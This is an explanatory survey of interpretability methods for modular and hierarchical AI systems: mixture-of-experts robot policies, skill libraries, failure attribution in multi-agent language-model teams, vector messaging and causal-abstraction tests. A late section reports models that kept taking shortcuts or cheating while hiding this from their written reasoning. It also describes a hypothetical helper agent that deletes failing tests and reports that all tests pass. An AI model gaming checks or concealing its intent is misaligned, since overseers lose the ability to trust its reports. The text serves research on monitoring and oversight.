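| D | No description | 66% on T2 |

If all 16 experts were used equally, each would account for 6.25% of use. A and B seem to correspond to phases that recur in many tasks, and in single runs the router alternates between them, as expected for carrying and releasing. C and D look like specialists for one task. Six experts were largely unused. Shah and colleagues interpret this as the model discarding unneeded capacity, but partial module collapse would produce the same pattern.

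The log also shows the order in which the policy uses its skills. On T5, the policy uses C to grasp a book and A to put it in place. On T4, it fails after using E and C more than five times to approach a cup, attempt a grasp, move the cup and let go. This pattern suggests a problem with the grasp, so an operator who saw it would know to look there. With a single undivided policy, the operator would have seen only a long list of joint movements.

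Still, the clips show each expert only in situations where the router chose it. If the router picks C only when the gripper is already at a handle, perhaps any expert would grasp there. To find out, Shah and colleagues overrode the router for single chunks. When the gripper was near a mug, experts C and E grasped the mug, while B moved away. In another case, the gripper had gone past the object, and reselecting the grasping expert led to a successful grasp.

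The override is the best evidence in the study, because it compares experts in the same situation. But Shah and colleagues give only a few examples and don't report how often each substitution worked. They acknowledge that many of the skills are task-specific and uninterpretable, and that experts sometimes do things unrelated to their supposed skill. Their router also failed to combine the skills for new tasks by itself. They report that the modified model performed about as well as an ordinary one trained from the same starting point.

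Shah and colleagues also appear to contradict themselves about expert C. In the frequency analysis, the router rarely uses C outside T5, and in the account of the override, it never used C on T4. But in the account of the failed run, the policy uses C repeatedly on T4, and elsewhere C grasps a stove dial on T2. If A and B each take 35–45% of the choices on T4, as the list of tasks suggests, at most 30% remain for C, E and all the others. The letters may refer to different experts in different parts of the paper, or the failed run may have been unusual. The conflict affects the conclusion because Shah and colleagues present C's grasp on T4 as a skill that works where the router would not have used it. If the router did use C there, the override still shows that C and B behave differently, but not that C's skill carries over to an unfamiliar setting.

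*From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes a model that selects experts separately for each action token, rather than once per chunk, and assigns the experts no meaning beforehand. According to the paper, differences between robots, tasks and places are entangled in the training data, so organising the experts around any one of them would be arbitrary. This design may well be right for performance, but it again crowds the log with expert choices for every token.

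### Deciding beforehand what the skills mean

If training leaves many experts without a clear role, a builder can assign the roles. Arranging policies in levels is not enough to make an agent interpretable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, counts hierarchical policies among those that people can understand from their form. But only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works it lists focus on interpretability, and researchers originally developed the approach to improve performance.

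#### Skill names from a vision-language model

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation*, take the meaning from language. Their method has four parts:

1. A vision-language model watches the demonstrations and divides them into segments, each labelled with a verb and a noun, such as "pick up red cup".
2. A small predictor learns to estimate the coming skill from the camera images and the instruction. It outputs a vector in the same space as the encoded labels.
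3. The router uses that vector to choose two of four experts in each of six layers, with the same choice for all ten actions in a chunk.
4. An extra loss rewards the router for treating skills with similar labels similarly.

The robot does not need the large labelling model once it is running. A person can find the label closest to the predicted vector. As the robot puts a mug on a plate, the closest label changes from approaching the mug to picking it up, then moving it, then placing it. Near the boundaries between these steps, several labels fit about equally well.

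The system succeeded in 97.0% of attempts on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 91.25% of attempts, compared with 47.5% for MoDE, an MoE policy whose router uses the amount of noise remaining in the action being refined. More than half of that gap came from handing a cup from one hand to the other, where the system succeeded in all 20 attempts and MoDE in none.

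Deng and colleagues tested reuse more directly than a frequency count can. They froze the experts and retrained only the predictor and router, 3.4% of the parameters, on new tasks. With ten demonstrations per task, success on LIBERO-10 was 84.0%, against 50.9% for an adapted MoDE. On new combinations of familiar actions and objects, the gap was much smaller, 66.0% against 63.5%. The new combinations are the harder and more informative test, because LIBERO-10's tasks derive from LIBERO-90, which the experts had trained on. The predictor's vector also feeds into the attention layers, so retraining the predictor can change behaviour without changing which experts are chosen.

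High success rates do not show that the labels are right. When Deng and colleagues replaced half the labels at random, success on LIBERO-90 fell only from 96.9% to 95.1%. They also found that skills with similar labels tend to use similar experts, but the extra loss trained the router to do that. In the plots that compare routing with task phases, they placed the phase boundaries by looking at the routing, so the two were bound to agree.

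#### A short program that chooses among neural skills

The top level can also be ordinary code. NEXUS, which Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, tested mainly on video games, puts readable rules above neural skills. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and surfaces for air. NEXUS has a neural skill for fighting, one for rescuing divers and one for surfacing. It chooses among them with these rules:

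1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, go to the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Each skill trains on its own reward, which is also readable code. All the skills learn from the same recorded play, including steps when another skill was in control. A language model drafted the rewards and rules, and the researchers then adjusted thresholds and priorities. A skill's name therefore describes what it was rewarded for, and the rules show why it is active, but the neural network that chooses its moves is not readable.

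Emunds and colleagues also tested a learned manager with no rules, and a mixed version in which the rules only limit the available skills and a learned network chooses from them. PQN, in the table, is a single network without skills.

| Agent | Score | Divers collected | Score with enemies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Learned manager | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Rules only | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 |
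| Rules and learned choice | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 |

These are averages over runs that varied widely. Even so, the last column is striking, because removing the enemies should make the game easier. An agent with rules goes for the divers when it sees no enemy, while the other agents had presumably learned to depend on having enemies to shoot. Readable rules don't always score higher. On Kangaroo, another game, the learned manager scored 1,889 and the rules 1,030, although the rules took the player further through the level.

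The researchers report that NEXUS's rules contain four conditions and need an average of three checks per decision. NUDGE, an earlier rule-based agent, has 46 conditions and needs about 24 checks. But NUDGE's rules choose the actual moves, whereas NEXUS leaves these to its neural skills, so some of its complexity is hidden in those skills.

The mixed version is harder to interpret than its code suggests. Its rules permit surfacing when oxygen is low, but they always permit fighting too. In the log, the agent surfaced at 7% of all steps, but at 70% of the steps where the rules allowed it. It collected divers at 20% of all steps and at 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it. Someone who saw only the percentages of all steps would conclude that the agent prefers collecting divers to surfacing. NEXUS also chooses a skill at every step instead of waiting for the current one to end, so a skill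 can lose control after a single move.

#### Eight formulas and a readable router

*SMOSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2025) makes the skills readable as well. Its controller has eight experts and uses one at a time. Each expert is just a set of weighted sums of the robot's measurements, one for each motor, and the router scores each expert with another weighted sum. The researchers tested the controller on six simulated bodies. The table compares its average reward with that of a large neural network and with the best score among earlier readable controllers, which the researchers read off plots in other papers.

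| Task | SMOSE | Best earlier readable controller | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,224 | 1,090 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,005 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 2,211 | 5,255 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,310 | 6,389 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −58.5 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 280 | 69 |

Reacher is an arm with two joints that has to touch a target, and its controller has only 480 parameters. Suppose the target is at (0.1, −0.1) and the fingertip is at (0.1, 0), so it is 0.1 too high. Leaving out small weights, the router's two highest scores are

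expert 8: −2.6 × (−0.1) + 10.3 × 0.1 = 1.29

expert 2: −3.5 × (−0.1) + 8.3 × 0.1 = 1.18

Expert 8 runs and applies a turning force of 3.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 to the first joint. Expert 2 would have applied −0.76, pushing the joint the other way. A reader can also see that the choice was close and which measurements decided it. None of the other designs lets a reader explain a single action this completely.

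It is still hard to say what the experts are for. Vincze and colleagues describe experts 3 and 4 as mostly moving away from the target, and suggest that expert 3 builds momentum for others to use. Readers can't confirm this from the weights, because it depends on which experts run next. The descriptions are also less certain than the formulas. Turning a joint anticlockwise raises the fingertip if the arm points right but moves it left if the arm points up. The formulas mostly leave out the arm's angles, so "away from the target" may be true only in some positions. Readers can at least catch such mistakes. For expert 2, for example, two terms have opposite signs in the text's formula and the chart of the weights.

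### Skills as functions in a growing library

Robots and game players usually have a fixed number of skills. DreamCoder, a system that solves problems by writing programs, adds new ones as it learns and builds them from old ones, much as Konidaris's skill-symbol loop builds levels on levels. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, have it repeat three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve its current tasks, using a neural network to suggest which functions to try.
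2. It looks for parts that the successful programs have in common and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions.
3. It trains the neural network on past solutions and on random programs written with the enlarged library.

The system creates new functions by compression, choosing the library that minimises the combined length of the library and all the programs rewritten with it. Suppose a pattern of 12 symbols occurs in five programs, taking up 60 symbols. Defining it once and calling it by a one-symbol name in each program takes 12 + 5 = 17. If the pattern occurred only once, defining it would raise the total from 12 to 13, so the system would not add it to the library.

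The parts that programs share are often hard to see. For example, one early program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number, and both use long recursive code. DreamCoder searches through equivalent ways of writing each program. There are about 10¹⁴ in this example, but it stores them compactly enough to search within minutes. Written one way, both programs contain the instruction "apply this function to every element", which DreamCoder turns into a new function that programmers know as *map*.

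DreamCoder's later functions call its earlier ones. On list tasks, it first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. Its sorting program makes five function calls. The same program would need 32 calls if written with only the starting functions, and would be practically impossible to find. On 108 text-editing problems, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

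Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with versions that stored whole solutions for later use. DreamCoder solved more new tasks, which suggests that finding shared parts matters more than remembering answers. They also report that DreamCoder tends to solve more tasks when its library is deeper, with functions that call functions that call others (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence, because each data point is one learning cycle, and both depth and success tend to grow as learning continues.

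The neural network affects which program the system finds, but the program alone produces the answer, which is a great advantage for a reader. Anyone can expand a function into its parts and check what it does. However, someone must be able to express the task as a program with suitable starting functions. This works for block towers, where DreamCoder learned routines for arches, staircases and bridges that Ellis and colleagues compare to options. But in that task it received the location of every block.

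Reuse is easy to count in such a library, but the count should include indirect calls. If two solutions call *filter* directly, three others call *maximum* and four more call *nth largest*, a count of direct calls gives *filter* a score of two. But *maximum* and *nth largest* also depend on *filter*, so an error in it could break all nine solutions.

### Building a reuse table from logs

For an agent with neural skills, an investigator has to work out reuse from records of what ran. A workable procedure is as follows.

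1. Log every decision with its task, run, time, chosen skill and permitted skills, and note whether the run succeeded. If layers choose separately, keep a separate log for each.

2. Join consecutive decisions for the same skill into episodes. Record how long each lasted and which skill followed.

3. For every skill and task, calculate the skill's share of all decisions, its share of the decisions at which it was permitted, and the share of runs in which it appeared at all.

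4. Calculate how widely each skill is used. A convenient measure is the effective number of tasks,

   N = 1 / Σ qₜ²

   where qₜ is the skill's share of decisions on task t divided by the sum of its shares over all tasks. An expert chosen 40% of the time on each of five tasks and never elsewhere gets N = 5. An expert confined to one task gets 1.

5. Show people clips of the episodes without the experts' numbers, and ask them to name the behaviour. Count an appearance in another task as reuse only if the names agree.

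The last step is the most work, and it prevents the most serious mistakes. Here is an invented table for three tasks, with the remaining decisions going to other experts:

| | Mug | Book | Pot | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert P | 40% | 40% | 40% | 3.0 |
| Expert Q | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Expert R | 0% | 50% | 5% | 1.2 |
| Q and R together | 50% | 50% | 5% | 2.2 |

P appears to be the reusable skill and Q and R appear to be specialists, but the clips could show otherwise. If Q and R both grasp, the agent has one widely used skill divided between two experts. The override by Shah and colleagues suggests that this happens, since C and E both grasped the mug. Conversely, P might carry the mug, open the book and stir the pot, in which case the three equal numbers describe three behaviours that share an expert, not one reusable skill.

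Like the load-balancing loss, the measure in step 4 gives the best possible score to a router that chooses at random. A high value is therefore informative only if the router's choice also depends on what is happening, for instance if the expert runs mainly when the gripper holds an object.

Other errors come from the choice of tasks and runs. Five tasks that all involve putting an object in a container are closer to one task repeated five times, so a skill used in all five has not transferred to very different tasks. A failed run can repeat the same attempted grasp many times, which inflates the count for grasping, so successful and failed runs need separate tables. A default skill, such as fighting in Seaquest, is assigned all the time not assigned to another skill.

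Finally, an empty cell doesn't prove that a skill would be useless for that task. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) point out in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent learns behaviour using one task's description of the world, it can't readily use that behaviour in another task. For example, a skill for opening doors has to ignore the colour of the door and the shape of the key. If the skill learned to respond to a red door, the router may never select it for a blue one, or the skill may fail when selected. Forcing the skill to run, as Shah and colleagues did, can tell these cases apart.

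## Tracing work through a hierarchy of language-model agents

In a team of language-model agents, the agent that divides the task among specialists is called the orchestrator. Its instructions and the specialists' results are text, so people can read a log of the messages directly, unlike a log of a robot's neural skills. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a defined prompt going in and a defined response coming out, but have trouble when they act as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Clear boundaries between agents therefore seem to help them work together, as well as making their work easier to trace.

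### Planning downwards and working upwards

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, built EarthAgent, a system for analysing satellite images. They began with a graph of the tasks in the field, where an arrow from one task to another means that the first must be finished before the second can start. They then sorted the tasks into layers so that every arrow either stays within a layer or points to a higher one. This gave three layers:

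| Layer | What its agents do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Synthesis | Answer the user's question | CrisisCommanderAgent, UrbanistAIAgent |
| 2. Analysis | Turn images into maps of land use or change | ChangeDetectorAgent, SemanticSegmentorAgent |
| 1. Data | Fetch and correct images | DataFetcherAgent, PreprocessingAgent |

Planning starts at the top. At each layer, a language model π picks a set of agents S, given the user's query Q and the choices already made above:

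S₃ = π₃(Q)

S₂ = π₂(Q, S₃)

S₁ = π₁(Q, S₂, S₃)

The work then runs in the other direction. If f stands for the combined work of a layer's chosen agents, and O for its output, then

O₁ = f₁(Q), O₂ = f₂(O₁), O₃ = f₃(O₂)

and O₃ is the answer. Suppose a user asks how many buildings a flood damaged. The top layer might pick CrisisCommanderAgent, which needs a map of the damage. The middle layer then picks ChangeDetectorAgent, which needs images from before and after the flood, and the bottom layer picks agents to fetch and correct them. If the final count is wrong, an investigator can open the map. A correct map puts the fault in the top layer, and a wrong one sends the investigator down to the images.

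Li and colleagues describe this sequence as traceable and auditable, but that depends on what each layer passes to the one above. If PreprocessingAgent finds that clouds hid a third of the city, but the map of changes has no place to record this, the top agent will count the visible damage and report it as the total. Li and colleagues also claim that the layers make it impossible to generate a logically invalid plan. This claim is too strong, because arrows can stay within a layer, so the layering alone doesn't stop a plan from running two preprocessing steps in the wrong order.

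The tests scored only the plans and did not run the tools. On 996 tasks, Li and colleagues compared the tools in each plan with a list of essential ones. EarthAgent had an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for three agents that debated a plan and 0.37 for ReAct, a single agent that alternates between thinking and acting. On a sample of 70 tasks, removing the hierarchy lowered EarthAgent's score from 0.62 to 0.39. But a separate score for how closely the plan's structure matched the reference plan fell only from 0.66 to 0.63. A plan can therefore be structured much like the reference and still include the wrong tools. Even with its hierarchy, EarthAgent left out about a third of the essential tools on average.

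### One lead and 999 helpers

Current teams can be much larger and have much less structure. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. In the prompt, one agent, the lead, was told to split up the problem, and the other 999 were told to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear.

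The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first formal proof of the theorem had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and used three times as many output tokens. Early attempts in that project failed because the agents lost track of what they had done. A platform called Prove2Me fixed this by keeping a graph that linked every statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. The larger team succeeded without the platform, but the graph had also given human readers a record of how the agents divided the problem.

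Instead of the graph, the team had a shared file repository and a shared database where agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. A chart of this team would show 999 lines running to the lead, but information could flow quite differently, since a helper might build on another helper's note that the lead never opened. To follow the work, an investigator would need to know what each agent read as well as what it wrote. This is feasible because every request to the model, the database and the repository went through one gateway.

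Because Lean checks the proof, readers don't need a trace to decide whether the proof is correct. Most tasks have no such checker, and a correct result doesn't show that the agents behaved acceptably while producing it. Anthropic therefore had a classifier check every shell command and file edit before it ran, while a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline.

### What a complete trace contains

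Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much a fuller record helps. They placed a small program between the agents and the language model to copy every request and response, so they didn't have to alter the agents. They collected traces of 220 failed runs from three systems. Each trace describes the whole system, including the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the code that connects them. For every step, it also records which agent acted, everything that agent received, its output, and each tool call with its arguments, result and status.

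They then had a language-model agent search the traces for the cause of each failure, with some of the information missing:

| Available information | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter because a bad answer to a clear request can look the same as a good answer to a bad request in a log that records only outputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for this reason, at least 21% of the failures in an earlier outputs-only collection cannot be reliably explained.

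Their format is a good minimum, but a hierarchy needs a few more entries.

- **The rejected results.** If three specialists return different answers and the orchestrator uses one, the trace should link all three to that decision. Otherwise it has the same gap as a router's log without the scores of the experts that did not run.

- **The source of each message.** Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, review an experiment that presented identical wrong claims either as a model's own earlier thought or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Moving a claim out of the model's own thoughts raised the rate at which it explicitly corrected the error by 23 to 93 percentage points. A transcript that keeps the words and loses these labels leaves out something with a large effect on the receiver.

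- **The files an agent inherited.** In another study they review, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they started from whatever their earlier fixes had left behind. No message needs to mention the damage for it to spread.

- **The state of anything random.** Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed by chance, and restored them to see whether a scripted agent's run would repeat itself. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another. Yet they departed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched. The final grades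 had been the same all along, so comparing only the outcomes would have hidden the problem.

### Who caused the failure, and when?

Most research on tracing failures uses Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. It has 184 logs of failed runs, which *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) divides into 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. The first group averages 9 steps per log and the second 29. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the original tests, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

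Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several of them. On the shorter logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 66.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step 52.4% of the time. On the longer logs, the best figures were 82.1% for the agent (Opus 5) and 39.3% for the step (Opus 4.8). These percentages come from only 63 short and 28 long logs, so one more correct answer on a long log adds 3.6 points.

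Other groups have built special methods. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* introduced CHIEF, which has a language model turn the log into a graph of causes and search backwards through it. *AgenTracer* is a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on failures that its developers located by replaying runs or created by inserting faults. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, run the log through a frozen language model and train a small network to rank the steps from its activations. Their comparison covers nearly all the Who&When logs:

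| Method | Right step, shorter logs | Right step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, asked about each step in turn | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

ReCast scored below the best of the models that Zheng and colleagues prompted, but above Claude Sonnet 5 and all the small open models. The two studies also used different logs, so neither approach is clearly ahead. At best, automatic methods now find the decisive step in about half of short runs and somewhat over a third of long ones. That is still useful to a person who will check the suggestions. On one of the systems that Chen and colleagues recorded, ReCast ranked the right step first 36% of the time and in its top five 78% of the time.

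Jin and colleagues also report a success rate of 91.4% on *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark. Its developers replay a successful run exactly up to some point and then insert an error, which has produced 12,326 failures with known causes. This solves the labelling problem, but inserted errors seem to be easier to spot than natural ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, without any special training, scored 63.6% on them, twice its best score on Who&When. ReCast had also trained on other examples from the same benchmark and could have learned what an inserted error looks like. The 91.4% is therefore a poor guide to how well ReCast would diagnose a team of agents that failed without an inserted error.

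#### When experts blame different steps

Some of the errors arise because the step to blame can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a research agent invents a date at step 4, and a checking agent approves it at step 6. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is 4, because correcting it would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues instead blame step 6, where the system missed its chance to recover. A developer could reasonably want either answer, depending on which agent needs fixing.

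Even with a shared definition, the experts who labelled Chen and colleagues' runs often disagreed at first. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses such disagreement with a benchmark that keeps several experts' judgments instead of forcing one answer. This approach seems better for a hierarchy, because an instruction, the resulting work and the later check can all be at fault.

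#### Naming the kind of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what went wrong rather than where. Based on a study of 150 traces, it distinguishes 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The first is faults in the system's design, such as agents that disobey their role or repeat finished steps. The second is failures between agents, as when one withholds information or ignores what another told it. The third is failures of verification, such as stopping too early or checking the result badly.

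These labels give developers a common vocabulary, but they don't establish what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that, according to the study itself, verification failures are also frequent in successful runs. If, for example, agents skipped a check in 60% of failed runs and 55% of successful ones, a reviewer who read only the failures would often write "skipped check", even though skipping it was almost as common in successful runs.

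Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that an explanation of this kind needs a rerun that restores the team's state just before the suspected step, changes only the part of the history identified as the cause, and lets the agents continue. Chen and colleagues gave their investigating agent this ability, and its accuracy at identifying the step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain was small, perhaps because a rerun can rule out a wrong step but doesn't help if the right one isn't among the candidates.

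### How readable messages can mislead

A lead agent can't read everything that 999 helper agents do, so the helpers' reports have to be short. If a helper deletes two failing tests and then reports "all tests pass", the report is true but omits the deletion. The lead will act on it, and someone who later reads the exchange will find nothing odd. Storing the files with the report lets an investigator discover the deletion, but only if they think the report is worth checking.

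Researchers can measure whether a summary has lost something important. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study of agents that, when their history grows too long, replace it with a summary. At 590 such points, the researchers rebuilt the situation and let the agent continue several times with the new summary and several times with a less condensed history. If the agent does worse with the summary, the missing detail mattered. The same comparison would work for reports that agents send each other.

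The reasons an agent gives for its actions may also differ from the actual causes. An orchestrator might write that it chose report B for its better sources when it chose B because B came first. Reversing the order of the reports and rerunning the step would test this. If the orchestrator now chooses A and writes that A has better sources, the order determined its choice.

Zheng and colleagues found a related gap between the information in a model's activations and its written answers. When asked which step had caused a failure, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered correctly on at most 14.3% of the shorter logs. A probe on the same model's activations found the right step in 47.6%. The researchers say that the model "knows" the answer but does not give it. This slightly overstates the result, because the probe was trained on labelled failures and may have learned which kinds of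 step experts tend to blame. Their next experiment is more persuasive. They identified attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that focus on the failing step, and fed the step those heads selected into the heads that write the answer. The model's own accuracy then rose to 30.2%. This method also used labelled logs to find the heads, but not to produce the new answers.

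Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have suggested a large improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise its models' written reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, had found a similar pattern at OpenAI. When they deliberately penalised a model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but hid its intent. They recommend against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

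The penalty affected one model's reasoning, but the same problem can arise in messages between agents in a hierarchy. If training rewards a team whenever the lead accepts a helper's report, it discourages helpers from admitting to shortcuts, because the lead is less likely to accept a report that admits to one. Developers who want to use the messages as evidence should therefore reward the work itself, checked without relying on the reports, and should not reward or penalize how the reports are worded.

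### Agents that exchange vectors

Communicating through text is also slow and loses information. To write one token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and discards the rest. The receiving model then has to process the text from the beginning. Several groups have let agents pass internal vectors to each other instead, as the layers of a single network do.

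Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, made the smallest change. Every token v has an embedding eᵥ, the vector by which the model represents it on input. Where an agent would normally pick one token, theirs sends the average of all the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities pᵥ:

m = Σ pᵥ eᵥ

If an agent gives "seven" a probability of 0.6 and "eight" 0.4, a written message would contain only "seven". A vector between those for the two words would also convey the uncertainty to the receiving agent. When copies of a model debated reasoning problems using such vectors, they were 0.5% to 5% more accurate than when they debated in words.

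Later systems pass on much more. A transformer keeps a cache of vectors for all the text it has processed, so that it can refer back to them. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues train a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. They report accuracy roughly 3% to 5% higher than with text messages, at about twice the speed. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou, Yang and colleagues have the agents do their intermediate reasoning in vectors too, and only the last agent writes an answer. These teams of agents ran about four times as fast as teams that used text, with accuracy up to 14.6% higher.

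A trace of such a team is hard to read for the same reason as a trace of an MoE layer. The log can still show which agent sent something, when, and to whom, but the content is a block of numbers. Pham and colleagues make their vectors readable by replacing each one with the token whose embedding is nearest. The blend of "seven" and "eight" then comes out as "seven", so the translation loses the extra information the vector carried. This method is also less suitable for a cache, whose vectors come from every layer of the model and need not lie near any token's embedding.

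Probes and sparse autoencoders can read part of a cache because it consists of ordinary activations. The tools Lindsey describes for translating internal activity into text could, in principle, do the same. But researchers built these tools to study single models. If a network has converted the message for a different receiver, a tool trained on the sender's activations may misread it.

A builder can test how much a translation misses by sending the receiving agent the translated text instead of the vectors. If the team of agents solves 80% of its tasks with the vectors but only 70% with the text, the receiver was using something the text leaves out, and a person reading the text will miss it too. Equal scores would suggest that the text contains what the receiver needs, but the receiver might have solved the tasks without any message, so the builder should also test it with none.

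## Testing whether an explanation matches the computation

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and its builder says that module A computes a + b and module B then adds c. The answers are always right, but they would also be right if A ignored b and B added it instead, or if B computed the whole sum. To find out what A does, someone has to change the system and compare the result with the explanation's prediction.

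The table lists five things that A might hold, with B doing the rest of the computation. The network's input is (1, 2, 3). In the last column, the tester replaces A's value with the value A produced for another input, (4, 5, 6).

| What A holds | Normal output | Output with A set to zero | Output with A's value from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| c | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| a | 6 | 5 | 9 |
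| a + b + c | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Nothing that B uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

### From prediction to exchange

The weakest test is to predict the system's behaviour on held-out inputs, meaning inputs that weren't used to form the explanation. A wrong prediction is evidence against the explanation, but a correct one may not distinguish it from its rivals. The explanations in all five rows predict 6, and they would agree on every other sum too. Held-out inputs also tend to resemble the ones used to form the explanation, so correct predictions on them are weak evidence that it holds in unusual cases.

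Removing a module shows whether the system depends on it. Setting A to zero rules out the last three rows, but not the second, because c equals a + b for this input. Also testing (1, 2, 5) would distinguish the first two rows, whose outputs would be 5 and 3.

Removing a module can make it look less important than it is. If two modules both store the capitals of Europe, removing either one may change nothing because the other still supplies them, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the system needs neither. Removal can also make a module look more important than it is. If module A always sent module B values between 40 and 60 during training, setting A's output to zero gives B a value it has never received, and B may produce nonsense. Replacing A's output with its average is less disruptive, but even an average of 50 may be a value B rarely received if the real values cluster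 around 40 and 60.

In a substitution test, the tester replaces the module with something else. For instance, ordinary code that computes a + b could replace A. If the system then works as well as before on varied inputs, the code supplies everything the rest of the system needs from A. The test is demanding because the explanation has to be complete enough to run. Passing doesn't show that A and the code work in the same way, since A might have memorised a table of sums. And if B doesn't use A's output, any replacement will pass, so the tester should also try removing A. A tester can also substitute one of the system's own modules for another, as Shah and colleagues did when they overrode a robot's router.

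Exchanging a module's value between two inputs tests what information the module carries. The module produces both values itself, so nonsense is less likely, although the resulting combination may still never occur naturally. Mankash and colleagues used a variant of this test when they added coordinate values from a prompt about right angles to one about rectangles. One exchange is rarely enough to identify what a module holds. In the table, for example, the result is 9 whether the module holds c or a.

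All of these results need controls. If removing the "chemistry experts" lowers a score by five points, removing a random group of experts of the same size might lower it just as much. To show that a hierarchy matters, a builder should compare it with a flat system with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. A researcher should also test an explanation method on an untrained network, where it ought to fail. The strongest evidence comes from exchanges that succeed when these controls fail.

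### Causal abstraction

The addition example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which builds a general method on the exchange. The researcher first writes the explanation as a causal model, a diagram that specifies how to compute each variable from earlier ones, and then matches each variable to its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a group of neurons always has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

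For the two-module network, one exchange works as follows:

1. Run the network on the source input, (4, 5, 6), and record A's output. If the explanation is right, this value represents 9.
2. Run the network on the base input, (1, 2, 3). A now produces its value for 3. Overwrite it with the recorded one before B runs.
3. Let B finish. It should add the base input's c to the source's a + b, giving 9 + 3 = 12.

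The causal model gives the same answer, 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The source's own c, which is 6, should have no influence, and an output of 15 would mean that A had carried it along. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, so testers usually try a sample. A source of (2, 1, 9) would be a poor choice because its a + b is also 3, so the output would stay at 6 both if A held a + b and if B ignored A.

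Unlike a probe, an exchange detects only information that affects the output.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = exchanges where network and causal model agree / all exchanges tried

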